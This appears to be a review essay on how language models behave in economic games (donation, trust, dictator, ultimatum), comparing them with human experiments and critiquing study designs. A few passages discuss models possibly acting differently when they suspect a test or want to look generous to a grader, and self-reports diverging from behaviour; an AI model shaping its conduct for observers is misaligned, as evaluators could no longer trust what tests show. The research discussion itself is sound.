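| Model | Indefinite, no gossip | Finite, gossip | Indefinite, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 96% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 0% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 54% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 0% | 100% |
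| o4-mini | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 0% | 69% |

Zhu and colleagues also report a finite game without gossip, but its figures are identical to those for their prisoner's dilemma with changing partners. The rewards fit only the prisoner's dilemma, so the donation figures are probably a copying error.

All four reasoning models gave often when giving could increase their own payoff and almost never when it couldn't. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models follow incentives, while chat models may cooperate even when doing so lowers their own payoff. The conclusion about chat models applies mainly to GPT-4o Mini and Llama 4 Maverick. In the two games where giving couldn't increase the giver's payoff, DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat gave as rarely as any reasoning model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave nearly as rarely. Each condition had only five runs, and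 some averages are imprecise. Qwen3-235B's 69%, for example, has a standard error of 24 percentage points.

DeepSeek-V3.1 offers the cleanest comparison, because its "Chat" and "Reasoner" versions are the same model with its thinking mode off and on. In these three conditions the two differ by at most 6 points. The gap widens when Zhu and colleagues lower the discount factor to 0.1, which is too low for giving to be profitable. The model then never gave with thinking on, but gave 27% of the time with thinking off. GPT-4o Mini gave every time. Not all so-called reasoning models stopped giving, since Kimi K2 gave 52% of the time.

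In one written justification at a discount factor of 0.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner puts the value of cooperating at about 2, which is what the formula gives. The model can evidently do the calculation, but such text may not reveal what drove its choice.

### Returns when others can gossip

Zhu and colleagues also ran an investment game, a trust game with a new partner each round. Both players can post about each other when gossip is on. Returns are percentages of the tripled investment, so investors break even at 33%.

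| Model | Invested, no gossip | Returned, no gossip | Invested, gossip | Returned, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 20% | 13% | 42% | 45% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 39% | 67% | 47% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19% | 27% | 24% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 0% | 0% | no choice |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | no choice | 70% | 47% |
| o4-mini | 0% | no choice | 32% | 25% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | no choice | 0% | no choice |
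| Qwen3-235B | 1% | 0% | 15% | 6% |

Zhu and colleagues report a return of 0% wherever nobody invested, but a trustee who receives nothing has no decision to make. The effect of gossip on returns is therefore unknown for DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini, whose investors sent nothing when there was no gossip. Researchers could measure this effect by giving the trustee a fixed transfer, regardless of what the investor would have sent.

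The same problem lowers some of the averages with gossip. Qwen3-235B's average return is 6%, with a standard error of 6 points. The average and standard error of five runs are equal when only one run is above zero, so Qwen probably returned about 30% in one run and received no investment in the other four. The 25% average for o4-mini may be too low for the same reason.

Among the models that received money both with and without gossip, gossip raised DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat's returns by 32 points, GPT-4o Mini's by 10 and Llama 4 Maverick's by 3. Transfers also grew, so reputation alone doesn't explain the increases. GPT-4o Mini stands out because, even without gossip, it went against its instructions and returned two-thirds of the money to investors it would never meet again.

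A simulated market complicates the contrast between chat and reasoning models. Sellers choose between high quality, which costs them 1 unit, and low quality, which costs nothing. Without reviews, a selfish seller should always choose low quality. The chat models chose high quality 0% to 17% of the time, while the reasoning models chose it 11% to 82% of the time, with o4-mini at the top. The reasoning models over-cooperated in this market, so a model's sensitivity to incentives in one game may not carry over to another.

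### Why an instructed goal doesn't reveal a motive

Paying people for their decisions in an experiment gives them a reason to want the money but leaves them free to care about the other player. In the investment game, Zhu and colleagues remove that freedom by telling the model in the prompt that other agents' welfare matters only through its effect on the model's own future rewards.

The experiment measures a model's skill at working out what a selfish player should do, and is weak evidence of what the model would do without the instruction. A model that would share half of everything by default and one that would keep it all will behave identically if both follow instructions and calculate well. Both will refuse to give when nobody can find out and give when gossip makes it profitable.

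If a model can't tell when returning money will increase its income, even when the prompt asks it to maximize that income, the returns it makes without that instruction are unlikely to come from a careful calculation of future gains. If it can tell, its default returns may be strategic, but the ability alone doesn't show that they are.

Giving that persists despite the instruction is harder to interpret. GPT-4o Mini may have a habit of generosity that the prompt didn't override, or it may have misjudged which option had the higher payoff. It gave every time at a discount factor of 0.1, which fits both explanations. A researcher could separate them by asking the model to state the payoff of each option before it chooses. If it states the payoffs correctly and still picks the option that pays it less, miscalculation can't be the reason.

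### Sharing under repetition and reputation

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also told their models to maximize their own points. They tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, against one another in four games under several sets of rules. The researchers left out the games' names and labeled the options with codes to discourage the models from reciting textbook answers.

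In one of the games, a simplified trust game, the first player decides whether to invest and the second decides whether to share the proceeds. They choose at the same time, so the second player can only reward an investment that he expects but hasn't seen.

| | Second player shares | Second player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| First player invests | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| First player doesn't invest | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

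The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff. In a single game, the second player always does better by keeping the proceeds, and a first player who foresees this doesn't invest.

Tewolde and colleagues report average payoffs rather than how often the second player shared. The two players' payoffs add up to 20 if the first player invests and 8 if she doesn't, whatever the second player does, so the average payoff shows only how often first players invested.

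| Rules | Average payoff | Implied rate of investment |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 4.6 | 9% |
| Repeated with the same partner | 9.3 | 89% |
| New partners, with each partner's record | 8.0 | 67% |
| New partners, with their past partners' records too | 6.6 | 43% |

In the single game, the older GPT-4o, one of six models, chose the cooperative option about half the time. That alone would bring the average rate across the six to about 8%, so the newer models hardly invested at all. They also nearly always kept the proceeds. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave away 39% on average as dictator in the experiment by Polachek and colleagues. The games differ, but the contrast suggests how far an instruction to maximize points can override a model's default behavior.

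With the same partner in every round, investment rose to 89%. This suggests that second players often shared, because if the chance of sharing is below one half, a first player who invests expects fewer than the 5 points she would get in that round by not investing. But she may accept that loss to encourage sharing later, so the investment rate is indirect evidence about returns.

Models invested less with reputation than with repetition. They invested even less when they could also see the records of a partner's earlier partners, although those records help a player judge whether the partner had a good reason for refusing to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the extra history, or the way the prompt presented it, did more harm than good.

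Their prompts gave an 80% chance of another round. By the formula from the previous section, a selfish second player should share if that chance is at least (20 − 10)/(20 − 4), or 62.5%, assuming that the first player stops investing for good after a betrayal. A selfish player could therefore earn more by sharing than by betraying.

Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of another round only in the prisoner's dilemma. The average payoff in that game rises in step with the share of cooperative choices, from 1 when everyone defects to 2 when everyone cooperates, so the rate of cooperation can be read from it.

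| Rules | 70% chance | 80% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated with the same partner | 86% | 77% | 84% |
| New partners, with each partner's record | 54% | 41% | 32% |
| New partners, with their past partners' records too | 47% | 36% | 41% |

Cooperation with the same partner barely depended on the chance of another round. A selfish player who expects a betrayed partner never to cooperate again should cooperate in this game whenever that chance is at least 50%. All three chances tested were above 50%, so a model that calculated perfectly would also ignore the differences between them. Testing whether models are indifferent to the future requires chances on both sides of the threshold. Zhu and colleagues used such chances in their donation game, where DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner went from always giving to never giving.

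In the reputation condition, the models cooperated most when another round was least likely. If they were concerned about future gains, their cooperation should have risen with the chance of another round, or stayed the same. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, which would be unexpected if they were rewarding good behavior.

The models' written reasons fit a strategic account better. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort these reasons into 15 types, including "strategic influence", which covers attempts to shape what others do later. Reasons of this type, or about whether the other player could be trusted, were frequent under repetition and reputation but rare when players could instead sign contracts or hand their decision to a mediator. Reciprocity came up only occasionally under repetition, mostly from Claude and Gemini,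 and not at all under reputation. The prompt asked for points, so it is unsurprising that the models wrote about how to get them.

### Announced and hidden endings

To show whether a model returns less in the last round, an experiment has to announce that round and report it separately.

The six-round game played by ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard had an announced ending. Ou and colleagues found that the amounts the chatbots sent and returned varied little from round to round compared with people's. A sharp drop at the end would have shown up as variation, so these models probably didn't treat the last round differently. The game that a die roll could end isn't a true test of a hidden ending, because players knew it would stop after six rounds at the latest.

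Zhu and colleagues provide the clearest comparison between games with an announced ending and games with an indefinite one. When both included gossip, announcing the end lowered giving by 100 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, 96 for o4-mini, 73 for Kimi K2 and 69 for Qwen3-235B. The drop was 94 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat, 60 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 40 for Llama 4 Maverick, but only 3 for GPT-4o Mini.

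The models that responded most to an announced ending did not give less in the last round, because they had given almost nothing from the start. People usually cooperate for much of a finite game, which can benefit even selfish players if some of the others might be honest. The reasoning models instead behaved as if they were certain that everyone else was selfish.

The instructions may have encouraged the refusals in the finite games. Zhu and colleagues' prompts for these games can include advice to use backward induction, starting from the last round. When they removed such advice from their indefinite games, they found that it had helped some weaker models but was not the main reason for cooperation. This doesn't settle how much the advice contributed to refusals in the finite games.

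GPT-4o Mini could have given less often in the last round of the finite game and still averaged 96%. Five runs of 36 rounds make 180 decisions, and only five of them fall in a last round, so a model that gave in every round but the last would still average 97%. Readers need the rate for each round to know how a model behaves at the end of a game.

In CoopEval, the experimenters always ran 15 rounds and gave later ones less weight, but they told the models only that another round would probably follow. The models therefore never knew that a round was the last.

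### A default prompt, a future and a dictator control

To separate a trustee's motives, an experiment needs a prompt that doesn't give the model a goal, a comparison of returns in otherwise identical games with and without future rounds, and a dictator game in which the model has the same amount to divide but no favor to repay. None of the main experiments has all three.

| Study | Goal or character in the prompt | Games with and without a future | Dictator control |
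|---|---|---|---|
| Ou and colleagues | None in one condition | Yes, but transfers could differ | Only to classify the human players |
| Xie and colleagues | A detailed character | Yes | For senders only |
| Zhu and colleagues | Own payoff | Finite and indefinite games, but no single game | None |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Own points | Yes, but without separate return rates | None |

Ou and colleagues' game would need few changes. The researcher could tell a model without a persona that a separate player has sent 8 of her 12 points, which leaves her with 4 and the model with 36. In one prompt, the game would end after the model's decision, and in another, the same two players would play another round. In a third, the model would start with 36 points and the other player with 4, and nobody would have sent anything.

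Suppose the model gives 12 points when more rounds will follow, 8 in the last round and 5 as dictator. The prospect of more rounds then accounts for 4 points and the sender's earlier transfer for 3. Something else, such as altruism or a fairness norm, must explain the remaining 5.

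## What giving without a strategic reason shows

When the recipient can't reject the offer and there are no later rounds, a dictator has no reason within the game to give, but giving doesn't by itself show altruism. She may give because she is following a norm of sharing, because half is the first number that comes to mind, because the experimenter will see her choice, or because she likes to think of herself as generous.

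### Other reasons to share

Someone who follows a sharing norm gives in order to comply with it. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, use a formula in which a player's utility is her own payoff minus a penalty for falling short of the norm, and the penalty grows with the square of the shortfall. For a dictator who gives a share *s* of up to half, under a norm of equal splits, this is

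1 − *s* − *k*(0.5 − *s*)²,

where *k* is how much she minds breaking the norm. Her best gift is 0.5 − 1/(2*k*), or nothing if *k* is 1 or less. With *k* = 2 she gives 25%, which is close to the human average, and with *k* = 5 she gives 40%. What the recipient gains from the money plays no part in this. She would give just as much to someone who had no use for it.

Half may also be a focal point, an answer that stands out when nothing else settles the matter. A person who writes "$5" for this reason would switch if another number stood out more, and she would be comfortable with other divisions.

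Hoffman and colleagues suspected that dictators were thinking about the experimenter. The dictators might expect their choices to affect whether he invites them back or which experiments he picks them for, or they might not want him to think they were greedy. Hoffman and colleagues add that drawing roles at random can look like an effort to be fair, which may prompt people to be fair in turn.

A dictator who cares about her self-image still has a reason to give when no one else can see her choice. To detect this motive, an experimenter has to give her an excuse for keeping the money.

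### Gifts that nobody can trace

To keep the experimenter from knowing what each person gave, Hoffman and colleagues handed 14 people an envelope each. Twelve envelopes held ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper, and the other two held only slips. Each person opened the envelope inside a large cardboard box, kept ten items and left ten for a stranger in another room. Every returned envelope felt equally thick, and an envelope without money could have come from someone who never had any.

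Of the 36 people who had money to divide, 84% gave $1 or nothing. Koch and Normann (2005), in *Giving in Dictator Games*, put the average gift at 9.2% of the money, compared with 24% in the ordinary game run by Forsythe and colleagues. That comparison suggests that more than half of ordinary giving comes from wanting to look good to the experimenter, but Bolton and colleagues found a contrary result, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

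Dictators may also care what recipients think of them, even if recipients can't find out who they are. Koch and Normann tested this by mailing the gifts to people picked at random from British phone directories. Some recipients got a copy of the instructions with the money, so they could see how generous the dictator had been. Others got an envelope of coins with no explanation. When recipients would know, 42% of dictators gave something and the average gift was 10.3%, compared with 36% and 9.4% when they wouldn't.

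Koch and Normann conclude that people who give in secret do so for internal reasons. But each group had only 36 dictators, and the difference of 6 percentage points between the groups has a standard error of about 11, so they could have missed a moderate effect. A larger experiment by Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner, described in Spiekermann's *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (2013), did find an effect. They had 701 members of the public play through a German newspaper's website, with either 1,000 or 3,000 euros to divide. Among dictators with 3,000 euros, 7.6% gave exactly 500 if the recipient would not learn the size of the sum, compared with 2.6% if he would. A few of them evidently wanted the recipient to think that 500 euros was half the money.

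Even if internal reasons explain all secret giving, those reasons may not be altruistic. Koch and Normann include concern for the other person among them, but also the "warm glow" of giving, wanting to think well of oneself and avoiding guilt.

### Choosing not to know

In a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang, which Spiekermann also describes, dictators could choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for the receiver, or $5 each. Seventy-four percent of them chose the equal option.

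Other dictators faced the same choice without knowing what the receiver would get. There was a 50% chance that the receiver's payoffs were swapped, which would make the $6 option better for the receiver too. Dictators could find out for free by clicking a button. Forty-four percent did not click, and 86% of those took the $6. Among dictators who clicked and found the original payoffs, only 25% took the $6, about the same as the 26% who took it when dictators knew the receiver's payoffs from the start.

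Anyone willing to give up $1 so that the receiver gets $4 more has a reason to click. Only the 26% or so who would take the $6 regardless have no reason to. If the two groups were alike, at least 18% of dictators would have shared if they had been shown the payoffs, but preferred not to know. A wish to feel decent while taking the larger payoff explains this much more easily than concern for the receiver does.

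Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result in a double-anonymous version, so concern about the experimenter's opinion does not explain it. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, pooled data from 6,531 participants across many variations of the experiment. They report that 40% of people avoid the information and that altruistic choices fall by 15.6 percentage points as a result. Their larger sample makes this a better guide to the size of the effect than the original experiment. A drop of this size also means that much of the generosity remains even when people can avoid the information.

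Spiekermann suggests, more charitably, that the people who don't click may believe fairness requires a sacrifice only when they are certain it will help. If so, they aren't fooling themselves, but they are still following a rule about when to share rather than trying to raise the receiver's income.

People also adjust their idea of what is fair to suit themselves. In an experiment by James Konow, pairs of people stuffed the same number of envelopes, but the dictators were arbitrarily paid at a higher rate. They kept 59% of the joint earnings on average. Konow then asked them to divide money between two strangers with the same unequal rates, with nothing to gain themselves. Leaving out those whose choices didn't fit the theory, 39% still favored the better-paid stranger. People who hadn't already been dictators split the money equally. After taking more for themselves, some dictators apparently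 came to think that the better-paid person deserved more.

### When dictators may take

List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, varied the dictator's options. The dictator and recipient each received $5, and the dictator received another $5 to divide. Some dictators could only give, while others could also take part of the recipient's money. In the last group, both players first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

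| Options | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, money earned | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

Suppose a dictator likes giving $1 best, and likes other divisions less the further they are from it. She would rather give nothing than take $1, so being allowed to take $1 should not change how much she gives. But adding that option halved the share of people who gave, which fixed preferences about how the money is divided can't easily explain.

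List argues that the available options change the norm. Keeping everything is a dictator's meanest option when she can only give, but once she can also take, keeping her own $5 and leaving the other person's money alone looks respectable. The results don't support pure selfishness either, because many people didn't make the most selfish choice. When players had earned their money, 66% neither gave nor took.

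### What a gift costs a model

People who play the dictator in these experiments lose a dollar for every dollar they give. A language model keeps no money, so it loses nothing by giving unless its training or the prompt makes the payoff matter.

In the norm formula, let *v* be the weight a player puts on each unit of money she keeps, which was 1 above. Her best gift becomes 0.5 − *v*/(2*k*). If *v* is zero, she gives half however little she minds breaking the norm, and she loses nothing by giving more than half. An altruistic player who puts no weight on her own payoff and even the slightest weight on the recipient's gives everything.

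A model loses nothing by giving, so the size of its gift is weak evidence of how strong its motive is. A model that splits the money evenly could be following a norm it would abandon if giving meant losing something. An even split is also an odd choice for an altruist with nothing to lose, since the recipient would be better off with all of the money.

Johnson and Obradovich (2023), in *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism in an artificially intelligent agent*, tried to attach a real payoff to the model's choice. They offered four OpenAI models tokens, the units in which OpenAI sells the use of its models, and promised to buy as many as the model kept. Before testing for sharing, they tested whether the models would take tokens when nobody else was involved, because without that baseline a gift could be just a random number.

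In half of these trials, the model could accept up to a stated number of tokens. In the other half, it could refuse some of the tokens, and writing 0 got it all of them. Using both versions guarded against a model that always repeats the largest or smallest number in the prompt. The most capable model, text-davinci-003, took the maximum 92% of the time, and the other three did so in 16% to 19% of the trials with a readable answer. When text-davinci-003 could share its tokens, it gave away a median of 30%.

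The refusal and sharing prompts are the closest comparison, since the model gets everything by writing 0 in both. It wrote 0 in 98% of the refusal trials, where any tokens it gave up would have gone to nobody. When someone else would receive the tokens, it gave less than 1% of them in only 6% of its decisions. The model therefore didn't give up tokens at random, although the word "share" may have influenced it as much as the recipient's gain did.

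It is much less clear that the model gave up anything by sharing, because the money went to OpenAI and text-davinci-003 had no use for it. The model gave between 32% and 36% to other OpenAI models, but 22% to the experimenter and 24% to a charity. Johnson and Obradovich compare this to favoring one's own group or relatives. But tokens for another OpenAI model also bring business to OpenAI, whereas the experimenter and the charity would have received cash, so a model that favored its developer's income would make the same distinction.

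The same model, text-davinci-003, advised imaginary users in Schmidt and colleagues' study to give away 64% of their money, more than twice its median gift here. Neither figure is therefore a good estimate of how generous the model "really" was.

Stated payoffs can still affect what a model does. In *Sparks of Rationality*, reasoning models given no explicit goal chose the gambles that maximized their expected winnings, even though they could not collect those winnings. They may treat the amount labeled as theirs as the number to increase, as a student does in a textbook problem. If so, the payoff would influence their choices, but a smaller one would not necessarily make them worse off in any sense.

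The experiment by Dana and colleagues could help test whether a model puts weight on its own payoff. A model that puts no weight on it has no reason to avoid learning that taking less would help the recipient. If a model could learn the recipient's payoffs but didn't ask and took the $6, that would be some evidence that it puts weight on its own payoff.

### An audience outside the game

Although Hoffman and colleagues could hide a person's choice from everyone, researchers can't hide a model's choice, because it is text produced for a reader. The prompt can state that no one will see the answer, but the model can't check this, and there is good reason to doubt it.

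A model's answer has a reader outside the game, either the user or a grader who scores it. This reader can still influence a gift after the responder's veto and the future rounds are removed, because the model may infer during the run what the reader would like to see. DeepSeek-R1, for example, speculated about the purpose of its ultimatum prompt. In Mei and colleagues' experiment, the older ChatGPT gave more as dictator when the prompt mentioned that the host was watching.

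Earlier training may also make models generous. Ma (2024) notes in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?* that OpenAI and others fine-tune models on human feedback so that they behave in ways people prefer. If raters liked generous answers, models may give them even if the prospect of a reader has no effect on them. Polachek and colleagues similarly suggest that several models may fall back on socially desirable responses. Hiding the audience in the prompt would remove the audience's influence but not the effect of training, just as a child who learned to share while her parents watched may keep sharing when she is alone.

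The pressure to look generous may also differ between games. Keeping everything from a powerless recipient looks worse than making a low offer to someone who can refuse it. A model whose choices depend on how they would look could therefore give more in the dictator game than in the ultimatum game.

Models have no obvious counterpart to the human concern with self-image. The closest is the self-description a model learns to give, which is a poor guide to its choices. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compared models' reports of their own altruism with their behavior and found a gap in 75% of the models tested.

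Models might also play differently when they suspect a test. The prompts are easy to recognize as tests, since few real users ask a chatbot to divide $10 with an anonymous participant. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence. They found that most models split equally in dictator-style games and seemed even more averse to inequality than people. The models' choices shifted easily, for example when the researchers masked the social context. But masking hides both the involvement of another person and the resemblance to a well-known experiment, so either could explain the change in behavior.

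A direct test would present the same division of money as an ordinary office task, such as allocating a bonus pool, and tell the model in half of the prompts that this is an experiment. If the model gave more in those prompts, some of its generosity would be aimed at looking good to observers.

### Altruism or an obvious number

Brookins and DeBacker interpreted it as fairness when GPT-3.5 gave away half of its money in their experiment. Dodivers and Rafaï (2025), in *Uncovering the Fairness of AI*, repeated the experiment but varied how much the recipient got for each dollar the model gave up. Changing this rate can distinguish altruism from a wish for equal payoffs, and it can also reveal a player who simply gives half whatever the rate.

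The table shows how much of $100 three players would give. The altruist in the last column maximizes the sum of the square roots of the two payoffs, the formula Mei and colleagues used with equal weights.

| Recipient gets, per dollar given | Always gives half | Wants equal payoffs | Altruist |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $50 | $67 | $33 |
| $1 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| $2 | $50 | $33 | $67 |
| $4 | $50 | $20 | $80 |

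Dodivers and Rafaï found that giving half was a focal point for GPT-3.5 rather than an expression of fairness. GPT-4o's choices fitted altruism better than a dislike of inequality.

The result for GPT-3.5 removes much of the support for calling it fair-minded, but that inference depends on what an altruist would do. If the altruist's formula used logarithms instead of square roots, she would give $50 at every rate, just like someone who always names half. Researchers could tell the two apart by giving the recipient $40 beforehand. At a rate of one to one, either altruist would then give $30, leaving both players with $70, while someone who always names half would still give $50.

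GPT-4o's result is the best evidence of altruism among these experiments, because its gifts seem to have depended on how much the recipient gained. It still doesn't settle whether giving cost GPT-4o anything. An altruist with no interest in her own payoff would give all $100 at every rate, so if GPT-4o held money back, something in the prompt or its training must have given some weight to the amount it kept.

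### How much the wording matters

Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, tested how far dictator gifts depend on the system prompt, the instructions a developer places ahead of the user's message. They tried eight system prompts on each of eight models from different companies. One prompt was empty, three were very short, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and four came from the chatbots DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini. They ran each combination of model and prompt on ten neutral wordings of the dictator game, ten times per wording.

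Most models centered on an even split under all of these prompts. When they deviated, they usually gave more than half. Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B often gave away most of the money, and only Qwen 2.5 7B leaned toward keeping it. Gifts above half would be hard to explain in people, but they are less surprising in models, which lose nothing by giving.

The short system prompts made little difference, except to Mixtral. DeepSeek's long prompt made several models noticeably more generous, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. Grok's had a similar effect on those two, while Claude's changed little. The list of affected models is uncertain, because the paper also lists Llama and DeepSeek among those that shifted but elsewhere describes both as stable.

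Each model also extracted the amounts from its own free-text answers, with no outside check. Errors in this step would make a model's choices look more erratic than they were.

The order of the effects matters more than their exact size. A user who plays the dictator game in a chatbot's app sees the combined result of the model and a system prompt the user didn't write. A researcher who queries the same model without that prompt may find a different level of generosity, and neither has measured the model on its own. Ma likewise found that personas and framings changed models' gifts without a clear pattern, and that giving a model a human identity did not make it behave like a human.

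Sensitivity to context doesn't by itself rule out altruism. People's giving in List's experiment fell from 71% to 10% when the options changed, but few would conclude that none of them cared about others. List's changes, however, altered what a gift meant. Einwiller and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash was far more generous when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it said "Bitcoin", although both names refer to the same currency. A player who gives because of what the recipient will receive has no reason to react to the label. Gemini also gave larger shares of larger sums, whereas people tend to give smaller shares as the sum grows.

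DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3 Haiku, by contrast, gave close to half across the different sums, units and wordings. They could still have been answering "half" by default. Einwiller and colleagues' experiment can't rule this out, because a dollar given was always worth a dollar to the recipient.

### Is a stable norm enough?

Asking for more than stable behavior as evidence of altruism may seem unfair. Johnson and Obradovich define altruism as accepting a personal cost to benefit others, and they apply the word to models they describe as non-living and non-sentient. Researchers also judge altruism in other species by what the animals do. And people still call a person kind if her parents taught her to be, or if giving makes her feel good.

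On this view, a model is altruistic if it has a stable norm of caring about other players' payoffs and applies it widely. It would give more when the gift does more good and less when the recipient is already rich. This pattern would hold under any system prompt and in any currency, whether the model reasoned briefly or at length, and even when nothing in the prompt hinted at a test. Whether the model also feels concern would make no difference to anyone who deals with it. An advantage of this standard is that researchers can check whether a model meets it.

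The standard is also demanding. A model that always splits the money evenly doesn't meet it, however stable its behavior, because it is following a norm about shares. Gemini 2.0 Flash fails the standard on the currency label. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) reports that reasoning models consistently cooperate less than other models across six games of cooperation and punishment, which casts doubt on whether models would still follow such a norm after reasoning for longer. GPT-4o meets one part of the standard, because its giving responds to how much good a gift does.

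The main objection is that the phrase "applies it widely" assumes what is in dispute. One model might give because the recipient gains, and another because readers approve of generosity. They would make the same choices in almost every dictator game, since readers nearly always approve when the recipient gains. They would differ only when approval and benefit favor different choices, for instance when the user would plainly be happier if the model kept the money. Calling both models altruistic hides the difference that matters most for predicting what they will do next.

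A defender of the behavioral view can reasonably accept this and add such cases to the tests, but no list is complete, and a model that responds to signs of approval may detect them in the new cases too. Evidence from inside the model, such as the direction that separates generous from selfish choices in Llama-3.1-8B, could help when behavioral tests are not enough.

The personal cost in the definition is a separate difficulty. A researcher could create one by giving a model a task and a limited budget of computing time, and letting it pass some of that time to another agent that needs it more. Giving would then make the model less likely to finish its task. But the task and the budget would normally belong to a user, who would also lose if the model gave time away. A model that kept the whole budget might therefore be acting selfishly or just doing the work the user gave it.

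## Whether models give for the human reasons

A model can resemble people in these games in three ways, each harder to establish than the last. Its average choices may match human averages, its choices may change as people's do when the incentives change, and it may make those choices for the same reasons. For example, many people offer more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game because they expect responders to refuse low offers, and a model may offer more for the same reason.

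A program could match human averages without giving for human reasons if it recognized which game a prompt describes and returned the average from published experiments. It would offer 40% in the ultimatum game and give 28% in the dictator game. This gap of 12 percentage points matches the meta-analyses, so the program would also appear to respond to the veto. It could even lower its percentage offers slightly for larger sums. Yet it would have no belief about the responder, and nobody's income would affect its answer. If the prompt added that this responder accepts anything from 10% up, a selfish person would offer 10%, but the program would still offer 40% unless a published experiment had included that condition.

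*Sparks of Rationality* reports that thinking models gave more in the dictator game when researchers induced sadness than in a neutral condition. Sadness shifts people's giving in the same direction. A model doesn't need anything like sadness to do this, because it may have learned from text how sad people behave.

Bolton and Zwick got closer to explaining why people offer even splits by letting proposers keep their share even if the responder refused. The even splits then disappeared. With models, researchers can also examine the reasons they write for their choices and their internal activity.

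### Offers above half

Araujo and Uhlig ran the ultimatum game with sums of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The model played for itself in half of the prompts and advised a user in the other half. The other player was either a person or another AI. In separate runs, they asked each model for the lowest share it would accept as responder. The table averages over all sums and pairings.

| Model | Share offered | Lowest share accepted |
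|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% |
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0.2% |

Every model offered more as proposer than it required as responder. A selfish proposer who expected responders to behave like her would offer exactly her own threshold, so the difference between the columns needs an explanation. The difference is largest for Llama 3.3, at 34 points.

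Llama 3.3's 44% is an average over two roles in which it behaved very differently. In the $10 game against another AI, it offered about 92% when it played for itself but recommended only about 20% when it advised a user. The type of opponent hardly matters on average because two opposite effects cancel. Playing for itself, Llama 3.3 offered a person about 22 percentage points less than it offered an AI. As an adviser, it recommended about 15 points more for a person than for an AI.

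DeepSeek offered people 27 points more than it offered AIs, while Gemma offered people 24 points less. Four of the six models offered a smaller share when the sum was larger. Llama 3.2's share fell most steeply, from an average of about 83% of $10 to about 44% of $10,000. Gemma offered a larger share as the sum grew, and GPT-5 mini's share stayed about the same.

### How much money the offers gave up

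To test whether the models were trying to earn as much as possible, Araujo and Uhlig estimated how much each proposer gave up. Let *U* be the sum and *T* the lowest offer the responder will accept. The most a proposer can earn is *U* − *T*. An offer of at least *T* earns her whatever she keeps, and a lower one earns nothing. The forgone share is

(highest possible payoff − actual payoff) / highest possible payoff.

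For a human responder, they set *T* at 25% of the sum, so a proposer dividing $100 can keep at most $75. A proposer who offers $50 gives up a third of that, one who offers $92 gives up 89%, and one who offers $20 gives up all of it because the offer is rejected. For an AI responder, they set *T* to the model's own average threshold in the same situation.

By this measure, Llama 3.3 gave up 96% of the possible payoff when it played for itself against another AI. Araujo and Uhlig conclude that none of the models seeks to maximize its expected payoff.

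That is a fair conclusion about Llama 3.3, but the calculation is a poor guide to the others because human responders don't all switch from refusing to accepting at 25%. A proposer who offered 40 to 45%, which earns the most in Cooper and Kagel's typical experiment, would appear in this calculation to forgo 20 to 27% of her possible payoff.

The sharp cutoff also turns small shortfalls into total losses. GPT-5 mini advised users facing an AI to offer roughly 1%, and it required roughly 1% when it was the AI receiving the offer. Its estimated loss is 96%, so many of its offers must have fallen just short of its average threshold. Llama 3.3, which gave nearly everything away, has almost the same estimated loss.

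DeepSeek lost money in the same way, but its loss was larger. It told users to offer an AI about 10% at every sum, but when it played that AI, the lowest offer it would accept ranged from about 27% of $10 down to 13% of $10,000. It would have rejected every offer it recommended, so the calculation gives a loss of 100%.

Using a model's own threshold as its belief about other AIs also assumes that it expects them to respond as it would. The prompts refer to "another artificial intelligence model", which need not be a copy, and the proposer has no record of its answers as responder. Even a person who would accept $1 can reasonably expect others to refuse it.

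### Fear, a mistaken belief or a story

Araujo and Uhlig also asked each model to explain its offer. Many explanations for the largest offers describe refusal as the main danger and recommend giving up money to avoid it. Mistral, advising a user to keep $1 of $10, wrote that this would maximize the chance of getting something. In the abstract of their revised version, Araujo and Uhlig accept this account, writing that such offers "actually reflect acceptance risk".

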